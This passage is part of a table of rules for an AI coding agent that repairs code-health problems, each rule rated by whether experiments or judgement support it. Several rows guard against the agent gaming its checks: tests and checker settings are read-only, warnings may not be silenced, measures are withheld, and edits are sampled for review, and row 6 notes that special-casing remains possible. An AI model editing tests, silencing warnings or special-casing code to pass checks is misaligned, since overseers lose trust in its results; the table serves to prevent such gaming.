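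| 5 | Duplication, coupling and argument counts may each get at most 5% worse than in the starting version. | Judgement |
| 6 | Tests and checker settings are read-only. Don't silence warnings. Report any test or warning that looks wrong. | Experiment, for preventing edits to tests; it doesn't prevent special cases |
| 7 | Change at most 200 lines and submit them separately from other work. If the repair needs more, stop and propose a plan. | Judgement |
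| 8 | Stop when the list is clear or after two attempts that don't shorten it. Making no change is acceptable. | Partial: later rounds add little, but nobody has tested this rule |
| 9 | Don't restructure files with a CodeHealth below 7. Suggest tests for them and wait for a developer. | Partial: guided agents break poor code more often, but the remedy is untested |
| 10 | Only the final version counts. The team will check it with measures not listed here and read a sample of the edits. | Experiment, for withheld measures; judgement, for announcing them |
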